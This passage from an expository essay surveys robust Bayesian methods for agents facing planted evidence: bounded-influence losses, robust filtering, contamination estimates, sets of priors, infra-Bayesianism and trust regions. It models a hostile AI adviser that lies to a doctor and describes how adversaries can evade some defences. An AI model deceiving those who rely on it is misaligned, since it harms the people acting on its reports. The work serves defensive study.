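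Suppose an agent has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then observes a value of 10. If it assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, its estimate becomes 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, even though 5 is unlikely under both the prior and the observation. If it instead assumes that errors follow a Cauchy distribution, the heaviest-tailed Student's t in common use, its estimate is only 0.2. Under the Cauchy assumption, an observation of 3 would give an estimate of 0.7, and an observation of 100 would give 0.02.

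An agent that expects planted evidence needs heavy tails in its model of the sources. If they are only in its prior, it becomes more gullible. With a Cauchy prior and normal errors, for example, the same reading of 10 moves the agent's estimate to 9.8, which means it accepts the reading almost entirely.

An agent can also arrive at the same kind of model by giving each observation its own unknown weight and inferring the weights along with everything else. In effect, it learns to distrust readings according to how badly they fit. Marusic and colleagues show that with normal readings and a gamma distribution for the weights, this amounts to using a Cauchy-type likelihood, so the posterior influence function is bounded.

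O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs they review cover fairly simple models and do not begin to address the complexity of models in routine use. An agent that combines many kinds of evidence is even further from the cases the proofs cover.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A generalised posterior replaces the log-likelihood with another loss. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give the general rule, which multiplies the prior by an exponential of the total loss:

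posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−ω [ℓ(x₁, θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, θ)])

Here ℓ is the loss and ω, the learning rate, sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule.

With Huber's loss, the score never exceeds c, so the posterior influence function is bounded. In the first section, replacing one of nine readings with 1,000,000 moved the ordinary Bayesian agent's estimate to about 100,009. An agent with the same prior that uses Huber's loss with c = 1.345 and ω = 1 still estimates about 10. Its standard deviation is 0.37, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary agent, which is reasonable because it uses fewer of its readings.

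Other losses come from robust divergences, which measure how far the data are from a model while giving little weight to data the model makes improbable. The density-power divergence, for example, weights each observation's score by p(x | θ)^γ, where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.5 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a reading 4 units from θ gets about 2 per cent of the weight of a reading at θ. As γ shrinks to zero, the weights become equal and the updating rule approaches Bayes' rule.

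A robust loss can also bias the agent's beliefs when all the data are honest. Marusic and colleagues simulated 1,000 waiting times from an exponential distribution, in which long waits are rare but genuine. Clipping treated the long waits as outliers, so the posterior concentrated on a rate of events well above the true one. This bias doesn't shrink as the agent collects more data. Marusic and colleagues removed it by calculating how much clipping would distort honest data and subtracting that amount, but the accuracy of this correction depends on the agent's model of honest data. Clipping doesn't cause this bias when errors are symmetrical, as in the nine readings.

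### Weighting readings as they arrive

Many agents receive evidence in a stream and can't keep revisiting all of it. The Kalman filter is the standard way to track a changing quantity from noisy readings. It predicts each reading and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, and this correction has no limit when the errors are assumed to be normal.

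*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) modifies the Kalman filter by multiplying the log-likelihood of each reading by a weight, W², that depends on how far the reading is from the prediction. Because the weight does not depend on θ, the posterior stays normal and the calculation is almost as fast as in the ordinary filter. The modified filter treats a surprising reading as if it came from a less accurate instrument. Duran-Martin (2025) proves in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* that the weighted filter is robust to outliers and the ordinary Kalman filter is not.

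One suitable weight is W² = 1/(1 + r²/c²), where r is the distance between the reading and the prediction. Suppose the agent's estimate is 10 with a variance of 0.1, errors have a variance of 1, and c is 3. A reading of 60 gets a weight of 0.004 and moves the estimate by 0.02, compared with 4.5 under the ordinary filter. A reading of about 13.1 moves the estimate the most, by 0.14, which is half as much as under the ordinary filter.

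But an adversary can send many such readings. When the filter tracks something that may be changing, its variance settles at a steady level above zero, so a series of readings that are each slightly above the latest prediction can move the estimate a long way. The order of the evidence also matters, because the weights depend on predictions made from earlier readings. If the planted readings come first and the agent knew little beforehand, later honest readings will look surprising and count for less. Genuine change also looks surprising at first, so methods for detecting changepoints matter here.

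### Inferring how much of the data is bad

An agent on the open web has no good way to measure ε. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) proposes a method, Hölder–Bayes, that infers ε together with θ and needs no description of the outliers.

The agent fits the model (1 − ε)p(x | θ), whose total probability is less than 1, and leaves the missing share unexplained. For a given θ, let S be the average of p(x | θ)^γ over the data the agent has, and let C be the average it would expect if all the data came from the model. S measures how typical the observations look. With the density-power divergence, the best estimate of the contamination fraction is then

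ε = 1 − S/C

If a fifth of the observations are so far away that the model gives them almost no probability, they add nothing to S. S is then about 80 per cent of C, and the estimate is 20 per cent.

Fujisawa and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,000 observations whose ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 1. They had added about 6 to the outcome in a share ε of the observations. When that share was 40 per cent, their method's average estimate of ε over 30 datasets was 0.399. Its typical error on clean test data stayed near 1, compared with 2.60 for standard Bayes and 2.32 for a Student's t likelihood with four degrees of freedom. A heavy-tailed likelihood, which has bounded influence, was hardly better than a normal one when the outliers were numerous and all shifted in the same direction by similar amounts.

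The method also flags individual observations that fit badly. Fujisawa and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the training outcomes in three public datasets and refitted an ordinary regression without the flagged observations. In one dataset, kin8nm, the method removed nearly all the corrupted outcomes and few others, and the error fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The results for Californian house prices were less stable, and one split of the data produced a very large prediction error. The method also overestimated the bad share in that dataset, at 24 per cent on average, possibly because a linear model fits house prices poorly. Even on the clean synthetic data it estimated a bad share of about 6 per cent in one experiment and 3.5 per cent in the other, so a small estimate is not evidence of an attack.

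The main weakness of Hölder–Bayes against planted evidence is that its estimate of the contamination fraction ε counts only fakes that stand out. Let ρ be the average of p(x | θ)^γ over the fakes alone. If the agent has θ right and plenty of data, its estimate of ε is the true fraction multiplied by 1 − ρ/C. Suppose γ = 0.5, errors are normal, and a fifth of the readings are planted. The agent will estimate ε at almost exactly 20 per cent if the fakes all lie 5 standard deviations from the truth, 11 per cent if they lie 2 away, and zero if they lie 0.9 away. In practice the agent also has to estimate θ, and the fakes will have shifted that estimate too. Hölder–Bayes is a promising way to measure crude contamination, but an adversary can drive its estimate to zero by planting plausible readings.

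### Is a generalised posterior still a belief?

If the posterior doesn't come from a likelihood, it is unclear what its numbers mean. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that a generalised posterior is a conditional probability only when its loss is a negative log-likelihood. Otherwise it is a "decision posterior", an optimal randomised decision rule, and its prior is a baseline rule instead of a belief. Bayes factors also lose their justification as a way to compare models, because there may be no joint probability model behind them.

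The practical difficulty is choosing the learning rate, ω. Doubling a loss makes the posterior narrower without changing which value minimises the loss, so the loss alone does not determine how confident the agent should be. With a flat prior, many clean normal readings and ω = 1, the posterior from Huber's loss is about 8 per cent wider than the variation of its centre from sample to sample. The posterior from the absolute distance, which centres on the median, is about 11 per cent too narrow. Setting ω to about 1.16 for Huber's loss and 0.80 for the absolute distance corrects the widths.

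Outside such simple cases, the agent has to estimate the right ω from its data. An existing method repeatedly refits the model to resampled data until its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It uses the covariance formula, which for a generalised posterior becomes minus ω times the covariance with the loss. A single ω may not be enough if the agent is estimating several quantities at once. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) gives the condition under which a single ω can match the true variation, and adjusts the shape of the posterior directly when that condition fails.

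Calibration of this kind corrects for chance variation but not bias. If a tenth of the data are planted on one side, resampling will reproduce them in about the same proportion, and the agent can end up with a well-calibrated interval around the wrong value.

Bissiri and colleagues argue that their rule for generalised posteriors is a valid update of beliefs and should not be seen "as an approximation to anything". It agrees with Bayes' rule when the agent knows the true likelihood. It is also coherent, meaning that updating on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once. A filter whose weights depend on its own predictions lacks this property, so the order of the evidence can change its result. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) adds that the standard posterior itself rests on three assumptions: a well-chosen prior, a correct likelihood and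 enough computing power to calculate it.

Sometimes the agent has no likelihood. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment's average effect. Many distributions of patients and outcomes are compatible with the same average effect, so knowing the effect does not determine the probability of the data. The standard approach must also model everything else, and errors in those models can distort the estimated effect.

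The defenders have a strong case on planted evidence, because an agent that ignores the possibility of planting computes its conditional probability in a model it has good reason to think is false. But an agent that acts only at odds of 1,000 to 1 needs those odds to reflect how likely it is to be right, and an uncalibrated loss can't ensure that.

Some robust rules avoid the dispute because they are ordinary Bayesian updates under a particular probability model. For estimating a centre, the exponential of minus Huber's loss is proportional to a probability density with a normal middle and exponential tails, so using it as the likelihood gives an ordinary posterior. Student's t likelihoods also give ordinary posteriors, and the clipped ratio in Huber's test is the true likelihood ratio of the least favourable pair. The biweight has no such interpretation, because its loss levels off and the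 exponential of minus that loss has an infinite integral. Where a likelihood with a bounded score describes the honest data reasonably well, it seems the better choice, because it protects the agent and lets its probabilities keep their usual meaning.

### What a bounded influence leaves out

Lecture slides by Loh list two requirements for a robust method. Small deviations from the assumed distribution should change its performance only slightly, and larger ones should not be catastrophic. The influence function addresses only small deviations. Fujisawa and colleagues call this kind of robustness "inherently infinitesimal" because it concerns a vanishingly small share of contamination.

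For Huber's estimator, multiplying the largest influence, 1.64, by the fraction of planted readings roughly predicts the worst shift in the estimate, but the prediction gets less accurate as the fraction grows. If an adversary plants 10 per cent of the readings far to one side, the predicted shift is 0.16 and the actual shift is 0.18. At 40 per cent, the predicted shift is 0.66 and the actual shift is 1.25. At 50 per cent, the adversary can move the estimate anywhere, although the influence function on clean data is unchanged.

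A bounded influence can still be large. In the 9,000-to-1 example, no observation can have a ratio higher than 9,000, so the influence is bounded, but one planted report is enough to persuade the agent.

The breakdown point describes how an estimate handles large shares of bad data, but it can be misleading for posteriors. Marusic and colleagues find that a posterior based on Huber's loss has a breakdown point of one half if the prior is flat. With a normal prior there is no breakdown point, because even an adversary who controls every reading cannot push the posterior arbitrarily far. Suppose the adversary replaces all nine readings in the running example with 1,000,000. Each pulls the estimate upwards with a strength of 1.345, and the prior, centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, pulls back in proportion to the distance. These forces balance at about 22, so the agent believes 22,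 give or take 1, when the truth is 10. The posterior has not broken down in the technical sense, but it is badly wrong, and more planted readings would move it further. Marusic and colleagues consider it undesirable for a loss that levels off to make breakdown impossible in this way, because the posterior then can't reveal a catastrophic failure.

Some methods have guarantees that hold when a fixed share ε of the data is hostile. In *Bayesian Robustness*, Bhatia, Ma and colleagues (2019) aim to recover the posterior the agent would have reached from the clean observations alone. Their algorithm samples values of θ by repeatedly following the slope of the log posterior, with added random noise. At each step, it discards the observations' most extreme contributions to the slope and takes a robust average of the rest. If the clean posterior has a single, well-behaved peak and ε is small enough,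 the samples end up close to that posterior. The remaining error grows with ε, and running the algorithm for longer does not remove it.

The algorithm needs ε as an input, because ε determines how many contributions to discard. An agent that can only say that between 1 and 10 per cent of its evidence is planted therefore has no single posterior to compute.

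## What changes when the agent holds a set of priors instead of one?

An agent that cannot settle on one prior can update many priors on the same evidence and compare the results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, which *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The comparison shows the agent how much its conclusion depends on its choice of prior, but it does much less to protect the agent from strong forged evidence.

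### The range of posteriors

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, apply the idea of contamination to the prior instead of the data. The agent starts from a base prior π₀ and considers every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where q can be any distribution. In this formula, ε is the amount of error the agent thinks possible in its prior, not the share of planted observations.

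Suppose the agent observes x and wants the probability of a hypothesis H. Let P₀ be the posterior probability of H under the base prior, and m the overall probability of x under that prior. Let M₊ be the highest probability that any value of θ inside H gives to x, and M₋ the highest that any value outside H gives to it. The posterior is lowest when q puts all its weight on the value outside H that best explains x, and highest when q puts all its weight on the best value inside H:

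lowest P(H | x) = (1 − ε)mP₀ / [(1 − ε)m + εM₋]

highest P(H | x) = [(1 − ε)mP₀ + εM₊] / [(1 − ε)m + εM₊]

For a claim that is simply true or false, this reduces to something easy. If the base prior gives the claim a probability p, the set contains priors from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to both ends. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the prior runs from 0.0095 to 0.0595:

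| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Lowest posterior | Posterior from the base prior | Highest posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.95% | 1% | 5.95% |
| 20 | 16% | 17% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 90.6% | 91.0% | 98.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.990% | 99.990% | 99.998% |

After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the agent should be wary of reporting 17 per cent, because a small change in its prior would have given 56 per cent. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million, every prior in the set leads to near certainty. The highest odds are 6.6 times the lowest in every row because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, which has no upper limit.

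Doubt about the likelihood does limit the report's influence. A 1 per cent chance of planting caps the likelihood ratio at 100, so the same set of priors gives posterior probabilities from 49 to 86 per cent after the million-to-one report.

A set of priors is no better than a single prior at resisting an extreme reading of a continuous quantity. Suppose the base prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, readings have normal errors with the same standard deviation, ε is 0.05, and someone plants a single reading of 60. The base prior gives a posterior mean of 30. Across the whole set, the posterior mean runs from about 18 to about 102. The agent can tell from the width of this range that something is wrong, but no prior in the set keeps the estimate near 0. Berger and Berliner also consider smaller sets, such as those in which q must be symmetric with a single peak. If the peak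 is at 0, the top of the range falls to 60 and the bottom stays at about 18.

Much of their paper is about using the data to pick one good prior from the set. Their "Type-II maximum likelihood" prior is the one that makes the observed data most probable. This is a bad choice when the data may be planted, because it selects the prior that most favours the claim the data were planted to support. In the example with a ratio of 20, this prior puts all of q on the claim, and the agent ends up 56 per cent confident in it, the top of the range.

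### Choosing an action

An agent with a range of probabilities still has to decide what to do, and *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* explains the two ends of the range as betting rates. An agent whose range is 16 to 56 per cent will pay up to 16 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and up to 44 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. If both tickets are priced above those limits, it buys neither.

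This agent follows the rule of worst-case expected utility. For each action, it finds the prior in the set that gives the lowest expected utility, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that natural axioms about preferences imply this rule. Other rules can lead to different choices. Suppose that acting on the claim gains 3 units if it is true and loses 1 if it is false, and that doing nothing gains nothing. The expected value of acting runs from −0.36 to +1.23 across the range, so an agent using the worst-case rule does nothing. Minimax regret instead selects the action with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best action under the same prior. The maximum shortfall is 0.36 for acting and 1.23 for doing nothing, so an agent using this rule acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed allowing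 any action that is best under at least one prior in the set, which permits both actions here and leaves the agent to choose between them on other grounds.

The worst-case rule makes it harder for a forger to push an agent into acting, but easier to stop it from acting. Suppose the agent's base prior gives a 99 per cent probability that a treatment is safe, with ε again at 0.05, and that it recommends the treatment only if safety is more likely than not. A forger needs a report with a likelihood ratio of more than 99 against safety to stop an agent that uses only the base prior. A ratio of 16 is enough to stop the worst-case agent, because its set includes a prior that puts safety at 94 per cent.

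### When evidence widens the range

In the table, evidence with a ratio of 20 widened the range from 5 percentage points to 40. Strict dilation is stranger, because the agent knows in advance that its range will widen whatever it observes.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a messenger then tells the agent "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know how often the messenger tells the truth, so its set contains a prior for every probability r of a true report, from 0 to 1. Before the message, every prior in the set gives heads a probability of one half. Afterwards, the probability of heads is r if the messenger said "heads" and 1 − r if the messenger said "tails". Because r could be anything from 0 to 1, either message takes the agent from a precise belief about the coin to total ignorance.

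This can make the agent refuse a good bet. Suppose it can bet on heads, winning $1.10 or losing $1. Before the message, the bet has an expected gain of 5 cents under every distribution in the set. After either message, the worst expected result across the set is a loss of $1, so the agent refuses. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to hear the messenger. Anyone who can send the agent a message can make it refuse, even without being believed. An agent with a single prior that treats honesty and lying as equally likely would stay at one half and take the bet, which seems sensible.

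### Brittleness

The most alarming results about sets of priors are in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), which begins with a case where Bayes' rule is robust. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the odd coin is 0.91. If the agent miscounts the coins slightly, or if the fair coins are slightly unbalanced, this probability hardly changes. Such stability is typical when there are only a few possible outcomes.

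The limit on the range of posteriors can disappear when outcomes are continuous and the agent records them very precisely. Owhadi and colleagues let every distribution in the agent's model change by a small total variation distance α. They assume that the original model gives very little probability to any sufficiently small interval, which is true of most standard models. They prove that if the data are recorded finely enough, the range of posteriors covers every value of the quantity that the original prior allowed. This holds for every α above zero and any number of observations.

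In their example, an agent wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and observes a single value of 0.5. Its model has a parameter θ, and the mean is high when θ is near 1. An altered model is almost identical, except that it makes values in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less probable unless θ is at least 0.999. Before the observation, both models give an estimate of about one half. Afterwards, the original model's estimate is still one half, but the altered model's is nearly 1, because the observation is far more probable under the highest values of θ. If the altered model instead made values in that interval improbable unless θ was near 0, its estimate would be near 0.

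A second theorem covers an agent that fixes only some features of its prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the longer paper, shows that even if the agent specifies a distribution for the mean, the mean square and any finite number of further moments, the posterior mean can still be anything from 0 to 1 once the data are precise enough. The more moments the agent fixes, the more precise the data must be. With one moment, the paper's lower bound on the top of the range reaches 0.9 when the agent knows its observation to about one part in a million. With five moments, the same bound requires a precision of about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that at a fixed precision, this brittleness seems to disappear as the number of moments grows.

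One objection is that the altered model was built around an observation nobody had made yet. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior always depends on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so the objection would rule out the whole method. Another objection is that no sensible person would believe in a model with such a gap. To address this, they limit how much the probability of the data can vary across the model. In their example, the agent estimates the chance that a value exceeds 0.75, and the highest estimate before seeing data is 0.5. If every distribution gives the data the same probability, the highest estimate stays at 0.5, but the agent learns nothing. The highest estimate rises to 0.8 if the probability can be between half and twice a reference value, and to 0.99 if it can be between a tenth and ten times that value. A tolerance of 10 per cent for each observation raises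 it to 0.98 after 20 observations. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

The reply to the first objection is fair as a point about method, but it leaves open whether an agent will ever meet such a prior by accident. That seems unlikely if the data arise naturally. It is more likely if an adversary chooses the data, because someone who knows the agent's model can look for an existing gap and plant an observation in it. The agent would get no warning from the total variation distance between the models, since the gap hardly affects that distance.

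This problem arises in practice when an agent reads documents. The number of possible texts is finite, but so large that the exact wording of any page has a tiny probability under every hypothesis. If a hostile source might have written the page, the likelihood ratio of that exact wording could be almost anything. An agent that records only "a trial reports a benefit" has just a few possible outcomes to consider, each with a reasonable probability, so its range of posteriors stays useful. Owhadi and colleagues similarly suggest that robust inference may require coarse models instead of highly sophisticated ones.

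Huber's test allows similar small changes to the distributions and still gives useful answers, because it limits how often the agent goes wrong over all the data it might see. The brittleness theorems instead concern the worst posterior after one particular set of data. Owhadi and colleagues accept that their bounds are not the only measure of robustness, but they show that averaging over the data does not remove every difficulty. If the truth lies outside everything the prior allows, the agent never reaches it, but moving an arbitrarily small share of the prior near the truth is enough to make the agent converge there.

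### Infra-Bayesianism

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have built a theory of agents around sets of distributions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) starts from the problem that the world is more complex than any agent in it, so none of the agent's hypotheses can be exactly true. The theory therefore allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0", for instance, leaves the remaining bits unspecified, so it corresponds to the set of all distributions that fit it. The agent assumes that an imaginary opponent, "Murphy", picks the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the policy that does best against this opponent.

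*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask, and the agent can win $1.10, lose $1 or refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the odds are favourable and bets. But Omega can ask a question Bob will get wrong unless he is right about both, which happens only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds a set of priors that includes every way Omega might choose the question, and she refuses to bet. Bob could also avoid the loss by believing that the question depends on how he is going to bet, but Gelb regards this as an odd causal structure for him to accept.

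The theory also fixes the problem with the agent that paid to avoid the messenger. That agent updated each distribution separately and ignored what it stood to gain or lose if the messenger had said the opposite. Diffractor and Kosoy attach this amount to each distribution as an extra number. Suppose the agent plans to bet on heads whatever the messenger says, and the messenger says "heads". Counting both branches, going ahead with the bet is worth 5 cents for every value of r. Refusing now would be worth −50 cents in the worst case, where the messenger always tells the truth. So the agent bets, as it would have wanted to before hearing the message. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

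Researchers later studied whether such agents can learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), the agent makes a series of choices, and an adversary who can react to everything so far picks each outcome's distribution from a set the agent must discover. The agent's target is the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the set. For a class of problems with linear structure, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient method whose total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard.

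Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent. In one test it chooses between an option that pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always takes the second option, which guarantees 0.4. It will not switch even if the first option keeps paying more, because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, an adversary could be making that option look attractive in order to lower the reward once the agent chooses it. This agent is immune to planted evidence about which option is better, but only because it ignores all such evidence. If the first option really did pay 0.7 and the second 0.4, it would lose 0.3 a round forever. (A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed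 probabilities would also take the second option.)

In the other main test, one option usually gives a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally causes a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophic loss in 4 per cent of runs, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the correct figure. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were risky suffered one in 65 per cent of runs. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, its shortfall against the best policy, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. So the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only when the Bayesian agent is badly wrong about the danger, and it does much worse in safe worlds.

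The closest example to planted evidence that Appel and Kosoy give is an AI that manages a portfolio while other traders learn from its behaviour and try to profit at its expense. Those traders change what happens to the AI, but do not necessarily forge records. The theory could describe forgery, since all the mixtures of 99 per cent honest documents and 1 per cent anything else form a set of the kind it uses. The difficulty is that an agent that reads a planted paper and reports that a disease exists may never find out whether it was right. In the settings that Appel, Kosoy and Pathak analyse, by contrast, the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes after each choice, so it eventually notices if its choices go badly.

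## How should an agent weigh advice from a source that may be hostile?

Much of what an agent reads is somebody else's conclusion, such as a reviewer's verdict, a forecaster's probability or another model's diagnosis. The agent usually can't see the evidence behind the conclusion, but it can limit how much it changes its beliefs in response. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives the best limit when a single adviser may be hostile. Its motivating example is a person advised by an AI, but the same mathematics applies when an AI takes the advice.

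### The trust region

The adviser sees some evidence and forms a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world. With probability α it is honest and reports that belief. Otherwise it is hostile and can report anything. The agent knows α and how often an honest adviser would hold each belief. It may also have evidence of its own, which is independent of the adviser's once the truth is fixed. The agent doesn't know what a hostile adviser would say, so it chooses the rule that maximises

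α × (expected payoff if the adviser is honest) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff a hostile adviser can cause)

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a trust region, which is a connected set of beliefs. The agent takes a report at face value if it falls inside the region and otherwise replaces it with a point on the region's edge. The agent then combines the result with its own evidence by Bayes' rule.

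To see why, consider the set of all responses the agent might ever make. A hostile adviser can send any message, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses are in the set, not on which message leads to which response. The agent can therefore match messages to responses in the way that makes best use of an honest adviser. If the best response to a reported belief is in the set, the agent should choose it, which amounts to believing the report. Otherwise, the agent should choose the response in the set that would do best if the report were true. The region is connected because the agent can fill any gap in the set with intermediate responses that give a hostile adviser no new way to do harm and suit some honest reports better.

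The stakes determine which point on the edge is closest. Let U(m) be the agent's expected payoff when m is the correct belief and the agent acts on it. The Bregman distance from m to m′ is the payoff lost by acting on m′ when m is correct:

D(m, m′) = U(m) − (expected payoff, under m, of the response that suits m′)

If a report falls outside the region, the agent replaces it with the nearest point in the region. By this measure of distance, two beliefs with similar probabilities are far apart if mistaking one for the other would do a lot of harm. A hostile adviser tries to leave the agent at the point farthest from what the adviser really believes. With more than two states, the region can have a complicated shape and may not be convex.

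### A doctor and an AI

In Dworczak and Smolin's main example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs more tests. An AI reads the x-ray and reports a probability that the patient is ill. The prior probability of illness is one half, and the doctor's belief and the AI's belief are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Acting on a probability of m′ when the correct one is m lowers the score by (m − m′)². A forecaster penalised by squared error loses the same amount, so the results below apply to both.

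By symmetry, the trust region runs from 1 − u to u. A hostile AI reports something above u whenever it believes the patient is probably healthy, and something below 1 − u whenever it believes the patient is probably ill. The upper edge has to equal the average belief that reports above it deserve, counting honest and hostile reports together:

[α∫ᵤ¹ μ dμ + (1 − α)∫₀^½ μ dμ] / [α(1 − u) + (1 − α)/2] = u

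This simplifies to 4αu² − 4(1 + α)u + (1 + 3α) = 0, and the solution between ½ and 1 is

u = [(1 + α) − √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α)

Dworczak and Smolin give an equivalent formula for the lower edge. They do not give the figures below, which come from a separate calculation using that formula.

| Probability that the adviser is honest (α) | Trust region | Most that one report can multiply the odds |
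| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 only | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 36 |

These limits are strict. Suppose α is 0.9, the AI reports a 99 per cent chance of illness, and the doctor's own evidence points to 20 per cent. Taking the report at face value would raise the doctor's estimate to 96 per cent. The limits reduce the reported chance to 76 per cent, which brings the doctor's estimate to 44 per cent, and the doctor orders no tests.

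About 81 per cent of the reports above 0.76 come from an honest AI, whose belief averages 0.88. The other 19 per cent come from a hostile AI, whose real belief averages 0.25, so the average belief behind all these reports is 0.76. A report of 0.99 counts no more than one of 0.80 because a hostile AI would place more of its false reports at the higher values. Dworczak and Smolin show that an ordinary Bayesian would also use the trust region against this worst hostile strategy, so the doctor has no reason to abandon the rule once a report arrives.

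Under the same assumptions, a doctor working alone makes the right decision 75 per cent of the time, and a doctor with an AI known to be honest does so 83 per cent of the time. If α is 0.9, believing every report guarantees an average of 77.5 per cent, based on 83 per cent when the AI is honest and 25 per cent when it is hostile. Using the trust region guarantees an average of 79.7 per cent, based on 82 per cent when the AI is honest and 55 per cent when it is hostile. If α is below about 0.86, a doctor who believes every report may do worse than one with no adviser.

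The hostile AI in this example knows only what the x-ray shows. If it knew whether the patient was ill, the upper edge would fall to 0.72 for α = 0.9 and 0.90 for α = 0.99. Huber's clipped likelihood ratios give the same values for contamination fractions of 0.1 and 0.01.

Unequal stakes shift the region towards beliefs where new information changes the decision less. Suppose a right decision matters ten times as much when the patient is ill. The doctor will then order tests on fairly weak suspicion, so information affects the decision most when illness looks unlikely. The doctor should therefore be warier of low reports. But solving the equations for α = 0.9 shows that the region moves only from 0.238–0.762 to about 0.246–0.774. In this example, the probability that the adviser is honest matters much more than the stakes.

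The doctor can trust the AI by degrees because the doctor combines the clipped report with their own evidence, which varies from patient to patient. Dworczak and Smolin find that an agent with no evidence of its own and only two possible actions should almost always trust either every report or none. In the previous section's example, acting on a claim gains 3 units if it is true and loses 1 if it is false. If an honest adviser's beliefs are evenly spread, the agent should act without listening unless α is above 0.9. The threshold is this high because honest advice helps only on the rare occasions when the claim is very doubtful, while a hostile adviser can talk the agent out of a good action most of the time.

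### How honest must an adviser be?

When there are only two states, advice is worthless if α, the probability that the adviser is honest, is one half or less. Suppose an adviser knows whether a claim is true, and is equally likely to be honest or to say the opposite. It will then say "true" half the time whether or not the claim is true, so the agent learns nothing. If α is lower, a hostile adviser can achieve the same result by mixing some true reports with its lies.

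With more states, a liar has to choose between several wrong answers. Suppose one of four suspects is guilty, each equally likely, and the adviser knows which. If α is 0.4, the agent can accuse whoever the adviser names and be right at least 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The advice becomes worthless only when α falls to one quarter. A hostile adviser can then pick a wrong name at random, so that each suspect is equally likely to be named whoever is guilty.

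Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states the threshold lies between 1/N and one half, and can take any value in that range. Above one half, advice always has some value if every piece of information helps the agent's decision. The threshold depends on how varied the adviser's beliefs can be. If an honest adviser's beliefs are spread symmetrically around a centre, a hostile one can always report the opposite of what it believes, and the threshold is one half regardless of the number of states.

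An agent that doubts its adviser can therefore gain by asking a question with more possible answers. An adviser who is honest 40 per cent of the time is some help in working out which of four suspects is guilty, though no help in deciding whether a particular suspect is.

### Distrust without assuming the worst

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe an agent that distrusts a source but does not assume the worst about it. Someone tells the agent that a signal comes from a process σ, such as an honest person writing messages. The agent believes this with probability τ and otherwise expects a different process, ρ, so it applies Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ.

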